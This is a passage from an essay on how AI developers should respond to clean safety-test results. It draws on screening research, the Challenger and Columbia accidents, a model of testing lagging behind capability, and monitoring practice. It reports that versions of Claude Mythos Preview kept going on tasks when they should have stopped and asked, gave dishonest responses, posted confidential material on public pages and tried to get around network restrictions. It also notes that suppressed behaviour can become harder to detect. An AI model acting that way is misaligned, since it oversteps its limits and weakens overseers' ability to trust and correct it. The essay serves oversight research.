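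In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered 50 known targets among 250 ordinary trials. People found more of the rare targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. But the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the inserted ones.

Many airports already insert fake threats into X-ray images of real luggage. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that this keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who find too few of the fakes, and let them return to work only after they pass a test. At the airport in the study, screeners found 88 percent of the fakes. But when professional screeners rated a sample of the images, 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible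 scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may therefore have found some of the fakes by noticing that they looked fake.

A developer could similarly slip transcripts of known misbehaviour into the batches that its staff read. This would measure how well the readers recognise a failure, though not whether the test provokes one. None of these experiments involved reading transcripts, so the effect may be larger or smaller for that task. An AI grader that scores each transcript separately has no memory of the previous ones, so it can't become careless in this way, but the people who check its verdicts can.

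### Getting used to warning signs

When a run is only nearly clean, people can also get used to the minor failures. NASA, for example, saw erosion of the O-rings, rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and continued to fly. In January 1986, hot gas escaped through these seals on the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew members.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the decision because managers seemed to have knowingly broken rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that she instead found that NASA had consistently followed a clear procedure. She called the problem "the normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept what they would once have treated as a warning.

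Vaughan's *System Effects* explains how this happened. After a flight with damaged seals, the next one often had less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the cause. Some damage exceeded the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected it to recur. Other damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the flaw was harmless. The formal review before each launch relied on the same engineers' analyses, so reviewers approved their conclusions. NASA later came to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank in much the same way, and in 2003 a piece of foam caused the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

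Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Before Challenger's last flight, NASA had completed 24 launches without losing a shuttle, which ruled out only loss rates above about 12 percent. It eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. At that rate, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 70 percent.

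NASA made the problem worse by cutting its safety staff while increasing the number of flights. Its internal safety organisation also couldn't run independent tests, which it might have used to challenge the engineers. An AI developer could make the same mistake by using a good record to justify cutting the team whose job is to question that record.

A possible equivalent in AI is a model that keeps trying to finish a task when it should stop and ask. This was the clearest theme in staff feedback on the final version of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought it resembled a milder, more common form of the severe incidents with earlier versions, and that is the right way to treat such a sign. But a company that saw it in several more models without serious harm could easily start to regard it as normal.

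A developer can't halt a release over every minor failure, just as NASA couldn't ground the shuttle over every anomaly, since every mission had some. But it can decide before testing what rate of minor failures it will accept, and it can keep counting them from one model to the next. It should give priority to failures whose cause nobody understands. Feynman objected that NASA officials acted as if they understood the O-ring erosion when they did not.

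### How testing falls behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when testing doesn't keep up with AI progress. They place every dangerous ability on a single scale of severity and estimate a model's danger from the most severe ability that any test detects. If testing has a constant sensitivity k at every level, and a model has passed a danger threshold by x units, the chance that no test has yet revealed this is

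e^(−kx)

They compare two testing programmes, one four times as sensitive as the other, on a danger scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. If danger rises by one unit per period, the sensitive programme takes half a period on average to detect that danger has crossed the threshold, and the weak one takes one and a half periods. These averages cover only the cases where the programme detects the crossing.

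Bova and colleagues then suppose that the developer does very little testing for dangers above level 6, perhaps because it has no money for new tests. The table shows the chance that neither old nor new tests have revealed the crossing by the time danger reaches level 10.

| Programme | Full testing at every level | Little testing above 6 | Little testing above 6, with the threshold also set above 6 |
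|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | under 0.1% | about 10% | over 80% |
| Weak | just under 10% | about 40% | over 80% |

Tests for dangers that no current model poses should find nothing today, but they determine whether the developer notices when a later model becomes dangerous. A developer that cuts tests because they have found nothing would cut these first.

In another simulation, competition between companies quickly reduces investment in new tests. Existing tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but then the models outgrow those tests and the estimates suddenly become much too low. A good record can therefore come just before the tests stop working.

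Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level of danger and tests for more severe abilities. A developer that tests only near the current level accumulates errors over time, while one that tests only at a distant threshold can't tell when models are getting close to it and may cut its testing out of a false sense of security. Waiting raises costs because the developer then has to build equally good tests in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

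The numbers are illustrative. The fall in investment is an assumption based on earlier work on technology races, and the model leaves out false alarms. Bova and colleagues also found it hard to estimate the sensitivity of real tests from published results, so a developer can't use the model to calculate its budget. I think the warning about cutting tests for future dangers still holds, because it follows from the order in which abilities appear.

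### Cut, repeat, enlarge, redesign or monitor

These are the main choices after a clean run, with the evidence that would favour each.

| Choice | Evidence in its favour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut or retire the test | It misses planted problems that another test catches, or no result would change a decision | Losing the only test for a future danger |
| Repeat it unchanged | It catches planted problems, and the new model or its uses have changed | Staff and models get used to it |
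| Enlarge it | It can provoke the failure, but the failure is too rare for the present number of trials | Paying for more trials of a blind test |
| Redesign it | It misses planted problems, or real use includes situations it leaves out | Losing the comparison with older models |
| Move money to monitored use | The failure is rare or hard to simulate, and staff can stop it or undo the harm | The first case may be too serious |

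Enlarging a test can be very effective when failures are hard to find only because they are rare. Increasing the number of prompts from 520 to 5,200 raises the chance of catching a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts from 41 percent to more than 99 percent.

The strongest candidate for retirement is a test whose result everybody knows in advance. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. Cybench measures ability, so a perfect score is worrying, but a safety test that every model passes, including models with planted faults, is just as uninformative. If such a test is the only one for its kind of failure, the developer should replace it before dropping it. A test that works but rarely finds anything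 can be worth keeping in a cheaper form, because new training can bring back an old fault.

Monitoring a model in use can reveal failures too rare for any practical test to find. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found clearly dishonest behaviour by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 1.5 million clean trials. Staff already generate many responses in their normal work, so the extra work is mainly reviewing them. Monitoring also found equally rare cases in which the model put confidential material on web pages that outsiders could reach, and Anthropic added automated filters to prevent this.

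Training records are another cheap source of evidence. Anthropic had an AI model review several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that Mythos Preview had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes. Money spent on reviewing such records can show testers what a new test should look for before anybody uses the model.

Monitoring can also interrupt users too often. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor for long-running models deliberately cautious, and has since been adjusting it to interrupt them less. Each adjustment could also make the monitor miss more, so OpenAI needs to test it with planted cases too.

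After their tests missed serious misbehaviour, Anthropic decided to run more tests inside real agent tools, while OpenAI built tests from its incidents and planned to test models over longer sessions. Neither company relied mainly on running more of its old tests. This was sensible, since both had found that their tests left out important conditions of real use. But their choices are weak evidence about what works best, because neither company published a comparison with other ways of spending the money. Both were also responding to known misses, and a developer with only clean results has less reason to suspect that its tests need redesigning.

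### Tests built only from past failures

Incidents are a good source of new tests because they involve real situations. But a developer that draws all its new tests from incidents will get better at finding problems it already knows about. Becker and colleagues' volunteers improved mainly at finding targets like the inserted ones, and testers who practise on last year's incidents may improve mainly at finding similar problems.

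The developer will also train its models not to repeat those incidents. Bova and colleagues warn that suppressing behaviour that looks dangerous can leave a model with similar abilities that are harder to detect. A clean result on an incident-based test may then show only that the model has learned not to repeat that particular incident.

I would therefore reserve part of every testing budget for situations where nothing has gone wrong yet. Anthropic's list of blind spots includes several, and planned product changes suggest others. If a company is about to let a model work for a week instead of a day, it can test week-long sessions first, even without a past incident to base the tests on.
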